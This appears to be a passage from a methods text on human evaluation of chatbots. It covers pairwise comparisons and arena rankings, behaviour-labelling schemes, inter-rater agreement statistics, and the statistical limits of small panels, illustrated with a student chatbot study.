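To choose their questions, Li and colleagues tried 13 wordings on about 20 people each and kept the ones that produced the most agreement. For interest, agreement was 86.7% when people were asked which speaker they would call interesting if they had to call one interesting and the other boring, but 69.6% when they were asked which speaker was more boring to talk to. The questions on engagement differed less. Agreement was 87.5% on which speaker people would prefer for a long conversation and 82.5% on which was more engaging, a difference of about one person in 20.

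The test was also very easy. Everyone who answered a question about interest or engagement saw the same pair of conversations, one with a person and one with a chatbot that repeated itself badly. A judge could pick the right speaker for any of these questions just by noticing the repetition. High agreement on such a pair shows that people understood which answer was wanted, but not that they were judging interest rather than general quality. Li and colleagues warn that agreement doesn't guarantee that workers interpret a question as intended.

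Li and colleagues' method showed significant differences in engagingness for 8 of the 10 possible pairs in one set of five speakers (four chatbots and a person), while Likert ratings showed them for 6. The Likert ratings came from an earlier study with different judges, so this wasn't a controlled comparison. Smith and colleagues later ran a controlled comparison of five methods, using three pairs of related chatbots. Each figure below is the share of preference comparisons won by the chatbot they expected to be better. For the two methods in which workers rated one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often the expected winner had the higher one.

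| Difference between the chatbots | Choosing between responses | Choosing between conversations | Choosing between chats with itself | Rating each response | Rating the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer or shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 82% | 55% | 58% |
| Larger or smaller model | 49% | 56% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| With or without training on dialogue | 93% | 70% | 66% | 64% | 71% |

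In the third method, each chatbot played both sides of the conversation. This saves effort because nobody has to chat, but Li and colleagues found that it can be unfair. One chatbot that was competitive in conversations with people performed badly when it talked to itself, and ranked last.

Smith and colleagues suggest that differences in length are easiest to see when two texts are side by side. They also suggest that replies that make no sense in context, which were common from the chatbot without training on dialogue, stand out most to someone in the middle of the conversation. These are guesses, each based on one pair of chatbots. For the methods that judged single responses, the researchers chose the scoring rules that separated the chatbots most, so the 93% is a best case.

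The answer format may even change which criteria show a difference between replies. When workers rated each reply separately, they found 44% of the longer replies interesting, against 35% of the shorter ones, but nearly equal shares engaging (70% and 71%). When they chose between two replies, they picked the longer one as more interesting 68% of the time and preferred it 63% of the time. Workers therefore found longer replies more interesting in both formats, but favored them overall only when comparing them directly with shorter ones. Workers who rated replies separately also answered all three questions on one form, which Smith and colleagues think helped them distinguish the criteria. If so, asking the questions together doesn't always strengthen a halo effect.

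### Votes in public arenas

Pairwise comparison has since spread to public websites called arenas. The best known, Chatbot Arena, opened in 2023 and later became LMArena. A visitor types a message, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. To turn the votes into a ranking, arenas commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength and assumes that:

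chance that A beats B = strength of A ÷ (strength of A + strength of B)

If model A beats model B in 75% of votes, A is three times as strong as B. If B is twice as strong as model C, then A is six times as strong as C and should beat it in 6 of 7 votes, or about 86%, even if nobody has compared the two. Evaluators can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

The calculation assumes that a single strength score for each chatbot explains all the votes. That fails if voters prefer A to B for its jokes, B to C for its accuracy and C to A for its brevity, because no ranking can match all three preferences. Li and colleagues looked for such cycles among seven chatbots and a person and found none. But voters don't give their reasons, so a developer can't tell from a high rank whether a model's answers are more interesting, more flattering or just longer.

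Developers can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, and it reached second place. The released version ranked far lower when the arena added it. Both rankings may have accurately measured what voters liked, but the first was of little use to anyone deciding whether to use the released model.

### Counting specific behaviours

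Researchers can ask judges whether each response does a particular thing, instead of asking for an opinion of the whole conversation. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compares this method, which it calls ABC-Eval, with three others. 46 undergraduates held 400 conversations of about 30 turns each, 100 with each of four chatbots, and paid annotators then read them. For ABC-Eval, the annotators marked which of 16 behaviours the chatbot showed in each response, such as contradicting itself, ignoring what the user had just said or reacting with empathy. They first had to practise on three prepared conversations, and only those who made few mistakes on the last one could continue.

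For the other methods, annotators used Finch and Choi's eight criteria to rate each response, rate the whole conversation, or choose between two conversations. The table shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots each method distinguished with 32 conversations per chatbot. The ranges cover the different labels or criteria.

| Method | Pairs with a significant difference | Median time per conversation |
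|---|---|---|
| Marking behaviours (ABC-Eval) | 0 to 6 | 15.2 minutes |
| Rating each response | 1 to 5 | 19.9 minutes |
| Rating the conversation | 1 to 3 | 2.8 minutes |
| Choosing between conversations | 0 to 2 | 4.4 minutes |

The label for false or invented facts distinguished the chatbots in all six pairs, but the label for insulting or hateful replies distinguished none, because the chatbots almost never produced any. Annotators also agreed more on most of the behaviours than on the ratings.

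Choosing between conversations did worst here, although it did better than Likert ratings in Li and colleagues' study. The annotators could answer "neither" when they saw no difference, which Li and colleagues didn't allow, and each pair had few comparisons. Together with Smith and colleagues' results, this suggests that a developer can't assume pairwise comparison is more sensitive.

Finch and colleagues also tested whether the criteria were distinct. They used each method's results to predict how the students had rated their own conversations, then removed the criteria one at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. Most of the behaviours related to quality added information that the others didn't, as did many of the ratings of single responses. The criteria for whole conversations overlapped much more, so once some of those ratings were known, the rest added little.

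The halo effect is one explanation, and the way the work was divided supports it. An annotator who rated a whole conversation answered all eight questions in one sitting. When annotators rated single responses, each criterion was a separate task, and the website assigned conversations at random, so the eight ratings of a response would usually have come from different people. Separating the tasks may therefore have done as much to make the criteria more distinct as judging one response at a time. A developer with few judges could easily test this by giving each judge only one question.

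Counting behaviours doesn't show how much each one matters. Violations of common sense, which appeared in roughly 15% to 20% of responses, were among the strongest predictors of a poor rating, while the use of facts was a poor predictor of quality. Finch and colleagues still recommend rating whole conversations as the most economical way to measure overall quality, and adding behaviour labels to find particular strengths and weaknesses.

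The list of behaviours also has no label for whether a response is interesting. If Maria is bored when her chatbot tells her that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, an annotator would mark the response as using a fact correctly, but none of the other 15 labels would record her boredom.

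## How far judges agree with each other

Two people who read the same conversation often rate it differently. If one judge finds a chatbot's story about monks interesting and another doesn't, a developer who asks only one of them can't tell how much the rating reflects that judge's taste. Researchers therefore have several judges rate the same responses and measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of responses to which two judges give the same answer. High agreement doesn't show that the judges rated carefully, because two judges who answered "yes" every time without reading the responses would agree 100% of the time.

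### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two judges decide whether 100 responses are comprehensible, and each says "yes" to 80, the same share as in the Alexa Prize annotations.

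| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: yes | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| First judge: no | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two judges agree on 75 + 15 = 90 of the 100 responses, so the observed agreement is 0.90. If each had said "yes" at random 80% of the time, both would have said "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the responses and "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.69.

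Now suppose the judges rate a better chatbot, and each says "yes" to 94 responses.

| | Second judge: yes | Second judge: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: yes | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| First judge: no | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They still agree on 90 responses, but chance agreement rises to 0.8872 because two people who nearly always say "yes" will nearly always agree. Kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872) = 0.11.

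The same thing happens with real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who checked the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether the dogs should breed. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the dogs passed but the examiners still agreed on 53, kappa rose to 0.77.

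The low figure reflects a real problem, not just a quirk of the formula. In the second table, 11 responses were rejected by at least one judge, but only one of them was rejected by both. A developer who wanted a list of incomprehensible responses to fix would therefore get almost entirely different lists from the two judges, even though both would put the share of such responses at 6%. Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on "yes" and "no" separately, which here gives 0.95 and 0.17.

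Some researchers also report an adjusted kappa, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1 and so does not depend on how lopsided the answers are. It would be 0.80 for both tables. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) compares a language model's judgements of whether conversations were sycophantic with a researcher's, and reports raw agreement of 94.7%, a kappa of 0.64 and an adjusted kappa of 0.90 from the same answers. *Clarify User Expertise* uses another coefficient, Gwet's AC2, and finds agreement of 0.52 to 0.87 among people rating accuracy, comprehensibility and satisfaction. Judging whether those people agreed more than the judges in another study requires knowing which coefficient each study used and how the answers were distributed.

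### Several judges and finer scales

In its basic form, kappa compares two judges and counts a 4 and a 5 as the same amount of disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of judges, allows for missing ratings and can count large differences more heavily than small ones. It compares the disagreement between ratings of the same conversation with the disagreement between ratings picked at random from the whole set. If the squared difference averages 1.2 for ratings of the same conversation and 2 for random pairs, alpha is 1 − 1.2 ÷ 2, or 0.4. A common rule of thumb is to require an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.67 for tentative conclusions.

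Alpha is also low when nearly all the answers are the same. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives two example sets of labels with the same raw agreement, 88.89%, but alphas of 0.24 and −0.06. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), three raters each found between 85% and 95% of a chatbot's replies coherent, yet alpha was only 0.46.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations. The rest comes from the judges and from chance. Versions of the measure differ in how they treat strict and lenient judges. Suppose one judge gives three conversations 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, always two points higher. A version that counts every difference in marks as error gives 0, while one that first subtracts each judge's average gives 1.

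Both answers can be useful. If both judges rate every conversation, the difference in strictness doesn't affect the ranking, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a chatbot deserves a 2 or a 4 out of 5.

### What studies of chatbots have found

Yi and colleagues had four annotators rate 250 interactions from 1 to 5 for coherence and engagement, and reported a kappa of 0.42. They call this moderate agreement and explain that the task is subjective. They don't say how they applied kappa, a measure for two judges, to four people, or whether close ratings counted as partial agreement. They also report no agreement figure for their four yes/no questions, and the 0.42 is little evidence of how consistently people answer those.

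Agreement was much lower when Finch and Choi compared one researcher's overall ratings with those of Alexa users. They used the 100 conversations described earlier, which were with their own team's chatbot. Kappa was 0.13 on the five-point scale and 0.22 when they reduced the scale to two categories, 1–2 and 3–5.

The published totals imply that the researcher and the users gave the same number of stars to about 30 conversations, compared with 20 expected by chance. With two categories, they agreed on about 60, compared with 49 expected by chance.

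The researcher was harsher than the users, placing 56 conversations in the lower category compared with their 40. This explains only part of the disagreement, which was mostly about which conversations were good. With the same totals, the researcher and users could have agreed on as many as 84 conversations, for a kappa of 0.69.

Finch and Choi suggest that someone who only reads a conversation can't accurately infer what it was like to take part. That is plausible, but the comparison involved one user per conversation and a single reader, who had more than three years' experience of dialogue research. The reader and the users could have differed because the reader didn't take part, or because of expertise or personal taste, and two users might have agreed no better with each other.

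Judges often disagree about the same conversation. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) reports how far crowd workers agreed when two of them rated the same conversation from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.41 for informativeness, 0.30 for relevance, 0.26 for engagingness and 0.13 for grammaticality. Agreement on grammaticality may have been low because the chatbots made few serious language errors, rather than because people can't recognise bad grammar. In an earlier study of the same conversations, Finch and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the chatbots' responses were hard to interpret.

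*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* examines readers' ratings in more detail, although people wrote both sides of the conversations. The researchers recruited 124 crowd workers and kept the 117 who passed checks for attention and speed and could recognise a nonsensical conversation. Each conversation received four to eight ratings.

The researchers first calculated an intraclass correlation without adjusting for how strict each worker was. It was 0.00 for 17 of the 18 statements, as if the conversations had made no difference to the ratings. When they estimated each worker's strictness separately, the reliability of a single worker's rating ranged from 0.12, for how human the recommender seemed, to 0.30, for accuracy and satisfaction. It was 0.22 for novelty and 0.23 for intention to use the system. Alpha gave similar results, from 0.14 to 0.28.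 The researchers conclude that workers broadly agreed on which conversations were better, but that differences in strictness had hidden this agreement.

Strictness probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.00 and 0.30, however, because the second calculation also counts it as error:

single-judge reliability = variance between conversations ÷ (variance between conversations + variance between judges + remaining variance)

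Since each conversation had a different mix of workers, differences in their strictness should have lowered both results by about the same amount. The zeros may come partly from how the researchers fitted the first model. Either way, one reader's rating gave a little information about the conversation.

### Averaging several judges

Since random errors largely cancel out in an average, several judges are more reliable together than one is alone. Let ρ be the reliability of one judge's rating, meaning the share of its variance that reflects the conversation. The other 1 − ρ is error. Averaging the ratings of k judges leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k, so the reliability of the average is ρ ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k). Multiplying the top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

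reliability of the average = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single judge's reliability is 0.2, the average rating from ten judges has a reliability of 2 ÷ 2.8, or 0.71. If a single judge's reliability is 0.4, the average has a reliability of 4 ÷ 4.6, or 0.87.

| Reliability of one judge | Three judges | Five judges | Ten judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
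| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

In the study of film recommendations, the average rating from about five workers had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for humanness. The formula predicts these figures from the reliability of a single worker's ratings, which was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. The figures illustrate the formula but don't test it, because the researchers obtained them by the same reasoning.

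The formula applies only if the judges rate the same items. If ten people all read the same 50 conversations, each conversation's score is the average of ten ratings. If they each rate a different conversation instead, nobody can tell whether a low mark came from a bad conversation or a strict judge. The peers who rated *SpeakEasy* had each talked to the chatbot themselves, so a developer can't put k = 10 into the formula and claim a reliability of 0.71 or 0.87 for the peers' scores.

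The judges' errors must also be independent. If all ten judges like the developer and give an extra point to conversations where they recognise the developer's jokes, the formula counts this shared bias as agreement about quality.

A reliability figure from one set of conversations may not hold for another. Suppose the variance between conversations is 2 and the error variance is 3, so the reliability, ρ, is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 0.4. A developer then fixes the chatbot's worst faults, and the variance between conversations falls to 0.75. If the judges' errors stay the same size, their reliability falls to 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 3), or 0.2.

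### Noisy ratings and repeatable averages

Developers often care more about which chatbot is better than about which conversation was better. To compare chatbots, they can average the ratings of many conversations, even if individual ratings are quite noisy. Ji and colleagues built their method around this idea.

Each crowd worker talked to six chatbots in random order, without knowing which was which, and sent at least ten messages to each on a topic of their own choosing. After each conversation, the worker rated seven statements from 0 to 100. Five of the chatbots were being tested, and the sixth was deliberately bad. It picked replies at random from a collection of conversations and replaced some of the words with words from another conversation.

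Ji and colleagues used the bad chatbot to screen workers, keeping a worker's ratings only if they scored the ordinary chatbots significantly higher than the bad one. In the first run, 173 of the 249 workers passed this test. Ji and colleagues point out that checking workers with conversations known to be good would let through anyone who gives everything high marks. Their test also doesn't require workers to agree with each other, so a worker who loved a chatbot that everyone else disliked could still pass.

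Discarding ratings because they differ from other people's is riskier. *Designing Precise and Robust Dialogue Response Evaluators* (2020) reports 3,600 ratings of how appropriate responses were, four for each response, with an alpha of 0.431. When the researchers removed outlying ratings, roughly one per response, alpha rose to 0.815. But dropping the rating furthest from the others would increase agreement even among people who answered at random, so the higher figure doesn't show that four new judges would agree.

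Ji and colleagues standardised the remaining ratings to correct for differences in strictness between workers, reversed the scores for the two unfavourable statements, and averaged all seven scores into an overall score. They tested five models, each with and without a persona (a short description of an invented character), for a total of ten systems. They then repeated the study with 248 workers, of whom 139 passed. The table shows the correlation between the ten systems' average scores in the two runs.

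| Criterion | Statement, in brief | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | The chatbot's English was fluent and natural | 0.960 |
| Interesting | The conversation was interesting | 0.952 |
| Topic | The chatbot stayed on topic | 0.951 |
| Repetitive | The chatbot kept repeating itself | 0.936 |
| Fun | The conversation was fun or enjoyable | 0.927 |
| Consistent | The chatbot was consistent throughout | 0.899 |
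| Robotic | It was obvious that this was a chatbot | 0.646 |
| Overall score | Average of all seven | 0.969 |

Individual workers agreed much less closely. When two workers who had passed the screening talked to the same set of chatbots, the correlation between their ratings was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. Some of that disagreement was probably legitimate, since they had separate conversations and chose the same topic only 5% of the time.

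The averages repeat so well because each one covers about 100 conversations. Suppose that a single rating typically misses a system's long-run average by 30 points. An average of 100 ratings then typically misses by 30 ÷ √100, or 3 points. Whether 3 points is a lot depends on how different the systems are:

expected correlation between runs = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + error variance of the averages)

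If the systems' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points and the judges' noise has a variance of 9, the expected correlation is 100 ÷ (100 + 9), or 0.92. With the same noise but a standard deviation of only 3 points, the expected correlation is 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 0.5.

Six of Ji and colleagues' systems scored clearly higher than the other four in both runs, which is enough by itself to produce a high correlation. Among the six better systems, the published overall scores from the two runs correlate at 0.82. The three worst systems were the same in both runs, but in reverse order. Significance tests at the 5% threshold gave the same result in both runs for 82% of pairs of systems. A developer comparing two similar versions of one chatbot therefore shouldn't expect the ranking to be as repeatable as the correlation of 0.969 suggests.

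The low correlation for "robotic", on which one system's standardised score fell from −0.04 to −0.44 between the runs, fits this explanation. The systems' average scores were closer together on that criterion than on any other in both runs. But fluency scores were only slightly more spread out in the first run and still had a correlation of 0.960 between the runs, so there must be other reasons. One may be that the statement confused workers, because the instructions had already told them that they were talking to chatbots. Some may have agreed with it because it was true, and others may have judged how mechanical the chatbot sounded.

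Correcting for strictness made little difference. Without the correction, the overall scores correlated at 0.959, and the scores for "robotic" correlated at 0.783, higher than with it. Most workers probably rated enough different systems for differences in strictness to average out. A small panel can't count on that if strict judges happen to rate one chatbot and lenient judges another.

### Disagreement as information

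All these calculations treat differences between judges as error, which isn't always fair. If a keen baker enjoys the story about egg yolks and someone who never cooks is bored by it, both may be giving accurate answers. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) calls such plausible differences "variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the judges can't all be right. It recommends that researchers publish every judge's answers instead of only a combined label, along with information about the judges' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly.

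Some disagreements between judges are mistakes. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which comes from lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from signal, which arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce noise, but forcing people to agree on a matter of taste would discard information.

Ratings of interest seem to depend more on taste than ratings of comprehensibility do. But a low alpha can't show whether judges disagreed because their tastes differ or because they were bored and clicked at random. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) offers weak evidence that taste matters. It compares a new set of ratings of recommendation chatbots with an older one. Average alpha was higher in the new set, at 0.436 against 0.327, and agreement improved on every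 quality except how much the system aroused the user's interest. However, the two sets covered different conversations, so taste may not explain the exception.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a way to separate four sources of disagreement. Some items are ambiguous, and even careful judges struggle with them. Some judges differ consistently from others, for example because they know more or are stricter. The same judge may answer differently on another day because they are tired or distracted. Their model also allows for tasks in which the right answer itself varies from person to person. When they applied it to judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, they found evidence of all four sources.

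Repeated ratings help to distinguish stable differences between judges from noise. Suppose two judges disagree about whether the story of the monks is interesting, and they rate it again a week later. If both give the same answers as before, the difference is probably stable, but if they swap answers, it is more likely noise.

A stable difference between judges can still be due to one judge's mistake. In one of Chew and colleagues' examples, two people twice assess the true claim that a lack of vitamin D can increase the risk of broken bones. The one who knows more about medicine says both times that it is true, and the other is wrong both times. But a judge who twice gives the same answer to "I want to continue the conversation" is hard to contradict, as long as the judge is talking about their own wishes.

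Adding judges makes the average rating more repeatable, but it doesn't remove differences of taste. The average describes the group, so a developer could learn reliably that bakers enjoy the story of the monks and still not know whether Maria would. A developer with ten judges could ask each of them to rate a few of the same responses again a week later. This would take little effort and give some idea of how much of their disagreement was noise.

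## What ten ratings can and cannot show

Ten judges each talked once to SpeakEasy, Emory University's small-talk chatbot, and then rated the conversation. Many student projects and early prototypes get no more testing than this. Ten ratings give little information about a chatbot's average quality, and even less about whether it is better than another chatbot, but ten people can find many of its faults.

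### The SpeakEasy study

Jeon and colleagues built SpeakEasy for college students who want to get better at conversation. Users talk to it aloud for about ten minutes about health, travel, films and music. GPT interprets what they say, but the replies come from scripts that the students wrote. The chatbot's persona is someone from Austria who wants to live in Barcelona. At the end, it tells users how fast they spoke, how many questions they asked and which words they overused.

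Each of the five students recruited ten people and wrote a separate evaluation plan, but the published results come from one of these plans. Its ten participants were peers of the student who recruited them. They were six women and four men aged 20 to 22, all from middle-class or upper-middle-class backgrounds. They answered 15 questions on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

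| Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did the chatbot meet expectations? | All ten gave 5 |
| Did it leave an impression? | All ten gave 5 |
| Was the length of the conversation appropriate? | Nine gave 5, one gave 4 |
| Was the number of turns appropriate? | All ten said that it was |
| Did it give garbled responses? | Average 2.8, range 2 to 4 |
| Were its answers unnaturally accurate? | No result given |
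| Were its responses comprehensible? | Average 4.8 |
| Were they on topic? | Average 3.8, range 2 to 5 |
| Were they interesting? | Average 4.2 |
| Did you want to continue? | Five gave 5, no average given |
| Did it disregard your emotions? | Average 3.1, range 1 to 5 |
| Did it reciprocate your emotions? | Average 3.8 |
| Did it explain the reasoning behind its feedback? | Nine gave 5, one gave 4 |
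| Were the facts in the feedback clear? | All ten gave 5 |
| Was there any bias in the analysis? | All ten gave 5 |

Four of these questions come from Yi and colleagues, whose judges read other people's conversations and answered yes or no after each response. SpeakEasy's participants answered once, about the whole of their own conversation. An average of 3.8 for staying on topic could describe a chatbot that always drifts a little, or one that does well for nine minutes and then ignores a question. The comments are more informative than the average, because participants said that SpeakEasy sometimes failed to answer questions and sometimes changed the subject before finishing with the last one.

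Half of the ten participants gave a 5 on the question about continuing, which now asked about their own wishes. The other five could have given anything from 1 to 4, so the average was between 3.0 and 4.5.

Jeon and colleagues also describe all four questions as determinants of coherence, although Yi and colleagues used the last two to measure engagement. This doesn't affect the results for each question, but averaging the four answers into a coherence score would lower the score of a dull chatbot even if it were perfectly coherent.

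The answers about garbled responses are hard to reconcile with the other ratings. An average of 4.8 for comprehensibility means that at least eight of the ten participants gave a 5, but when the same people were asked whether the chatbot gave garbled responses, their answers averaged 2.8, close to "undecided". They may have counted clear scripted sentences as "garbled" when these did not answer the question, since the faults they mentioned were wrong answers and ignored questions.

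It is also unclear whether high or low ratings were good. Someone who disagrees that the responses were garbled is praising the chatbot, but Jeon and colleagues explain the answers "undecided" and "disagree" by listing its faults. They may have treated 5 as the best mark for every question. The last row of the table also suggests this. Taken literally, it shows that all ten participants strongly agreed that the analysis was biased, but the students report this as a good result. Alternatively, some participants may have stopped reading closely and ticked 5 for every remaining question.

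The direction of the scale barely affects the average, because reversing the scale turns 2.8 into 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. But it determines whether a participant who answered 2 was praising the chatbot or criticizing it. Asking participants for an example of a garbled response would have shown which way they read the scale.

The study had no comparison system, so we cannot tell whether 4.2 for interest is a high score from these ten people. They might have given the same score to any chatbot that spoke aloud. Jeon and colleagues attribute the perfect marks for expectations and impression more to the voice technology than to the conversation. Most of the five who gave top marks for wanting to continue said they loved being able to speak to a chatbot. A typed version with the same script would have shown how much of their enthusiasm was for the voice.

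The students also don't say why they chose this plan's results over those of the other four. They included several poor scores, so there is little sign that they picked the most flattering set. Still, picking the best of several results can inflate a score by luck alone. If five panels of ten people rate the same chatbot, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the five averages will typically be almost 0.4 points above the true value.

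### How uncertain the scores are

Suppose for now that the ten participants were a random sample of SpeakEasy's potential users. They weren't, but the calculation shows how much uncertainty would remain even if they had been. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that includes the true value for 95% of random samples. For an average of n ratings, it is:

interval = average ± t × standard deviation ÷ √n

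The multiplier t depends on the number of ratings and is 2.26 for ten. Jeon and colleagues give no standard deviations. If the standard deviation for "on topic" was 1, the interval is 3.8 ± 2.26 × 1 ÷ √10, or 3.8 ± 0.7. The true average could plausibly be from 3.1, barely better than "undecided", to 4.5.

The published range makes it possible to check that assumption. If ten whole-number ratings run from 2 to 5 and average 3.8, their standard deviation must be between 0.79 and 1.55. The lowest value would mean one 2, one 3, seven 4s and one 5, with nearly everyone fairly satisfied. The highest would mean four 2s and six 5s, so the chatbot did very well with six people and badly with four. The margin of error is therefore between 0.6 and 1.1 points, and the average alone can't distinguish these two cases.

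The formula works less well near the ends of the scale. If eight people gave 5 for comprehensibility and two gave 4, the interval runs from 4.5 to 5.1, although nobody can give more than 5.

Counts need a different calculation. Five of the ten participants gave the top mark for wanting to continue, and the 95% interval for the share of all users who would give that mark is 19% to 81%. If the true share were at the lower limit, five or more people in a panel of ten would give the top mark only 2.5% of the time, which is also how often five or fewer would give it if the share were at the upper limit.

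Even when all ten participants give a 5, the interval for the share of users who would do so is 69% to 100%, because 0.69¹⁰ is about 0.025. So about three in ten users might still not have given SpeakEasy a 5 for meeting their expectations.

These intervals assume random sampling and account only for sampling error. They don't account for differences between a student's peers and other users, and a larger panel recruited in the same way would give narrower intervals without being any more representative.

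Ten people can give better evidence about large differences between the scores on two questions, because each person answered both. Comprehensibility scored one point higher than staying on topic. If the standard deviation of the individual differences was 1, the interval for that gap is 0.3 to 1.7. The students were therefore probably right to make answering questions their first priority for improvement. But the gap of 0.4 between "interesting" and "on topic" could easily be due to chance, because on the same assumption its interval is −0.3 to 1.1.

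### Comparing two versions

Suppose that the students improve SpeakEasy and have ten new people rate it. Whether they will notice the improvement depends on the study's statistical power, the chance that a test detects a difference that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. To compare two averages, they need roughly this many ratings for each system:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

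The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power.

The Alexa Prize gives realistic values. Venkatesh and colleagues report that the average rating of all the competing chatbots rose 0.4 points, from 2.76 to 3.16, after months of work by university teams before the finals. The standard deviation of the ratings was 1.5. Detecting such an improvement takes 2 × 7.84 × (1.5 ÷ 0.4)², or about 220 ratings per system, and Amazon had hundreds of thousands. The table shows the smallest difference that smaller studies can detect with 80% power. Its second column uses a smaller standard deviation, which a more uniform group of judges might have.

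| Ratings per system | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 1.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 220 | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

A difference of 1.9 points is almost half the range of a five-point scale. If the real improvement is 0.4 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, ten ratings per system will produce a significant result about 9% of the time. In more than a quarter of such comparisons, the improved version will score lower than the old one. A significant result would also be misleading, because the observed difference must be at least 1.3 points, over three times the real one, to pass the test.

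The students could learn more from ten people by having each person try both versions in random order. A judge's strictness would then affect both scores and cancel out in the comparison. The students could also ask which version each person preferred. In five user studies by Venkatesh and colleagues, people rated three chatbots from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to more than one chatbot but still had a clear order of preference.

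Ten preferences are still very few. At least nine of the ten people must choose the same version for the result to be significant, since a split of eight to two or wider happens 11% of the time by chance. If 80% of all users prefer the new version, nine or more people will choose it in only 38% of panels.

With one judge per conversation, the students also can't measure how far judges agree, because they can't separate differences between judges from differences between conversations. They can still calculate a confidence interval for the average, since the spread of the ratings includes both. But they can't tell whether a 2 for staying on topic came from a bad conversation, in which case the script needs work, or just a strict judge, in which case it may not.

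Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) faced the same problem in *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, where crowd workers rated their own conversations. They had a small group of experts read and rate 60 of the conversations, and found moderate agreement with the participants, between 0.44 and 0.51. SpeakEasy logs every conversation, so the students could have had participants read and rate each other's.

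Ten ratings are too few to prove that readers agree at all. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* calculates that 200 conversations, each rated by five readers (1,000 ratings in all), give 80% power to detect a single-reader reliability as low as 0.06.

### Finding faults

One participant told SpeakEasy that they were crying, and it replied, "I enjoy crying." This is clearly a bad reply, even without an average or a confidence interval. The students already knew that the chatbot sometimes responded cheerfully to bad news. They had limited its calls to GPT to keep it fast, so it couldn't always check the user's mood. This example was bad enough that they said they had to fix the problem.

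Small panels are much better suited to finding faults like this. If a fault affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n people will meet it is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault that affects one user in ten, a panel of ten has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

| Share of users affected | Five people | Ten people | Thirty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
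| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |

Finding no faults is much weaker evidence. Ten people have a 6% chance of all missing a fault that affects a quarter of users, and a 90% chance of all missing one that affects one user in 100. If thousands of people will use the chatbot, the rarer fault also matters. A panel of ten also does not show how common a fault is. If one participant in ten encounters a fault, the 95% interval for the share of users affected is 0.3% to 45%.

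Researchers who test websites and other software have long argued about the same formula. Nielsen (2000) says in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* that a single user ran into 31% of a design's usability problems, on average across many projects. By the formula, five users should find 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84% of the problems, which Nielsen gives as 85%. Later users mostly run into problems the developers already know about.

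Nielsen accepts that finding all the problems takes at least 15 users, but he recommends that a developer with the budget for 15 test them in three rounds of five and fix the problems found between rounds. Repeating the test helps because some fixes won't work, others will cause new problems, and serious early problems can stop users from getting far enough to discover deeper ones. The five-user rule applies only to people who will use the product in similar ways, so for a site meant for both parents and children, Nielsen recommends three or four users from each group. The rule is also meant for finding problems, and for studies that measure usability in numbers he recommends 20 users.

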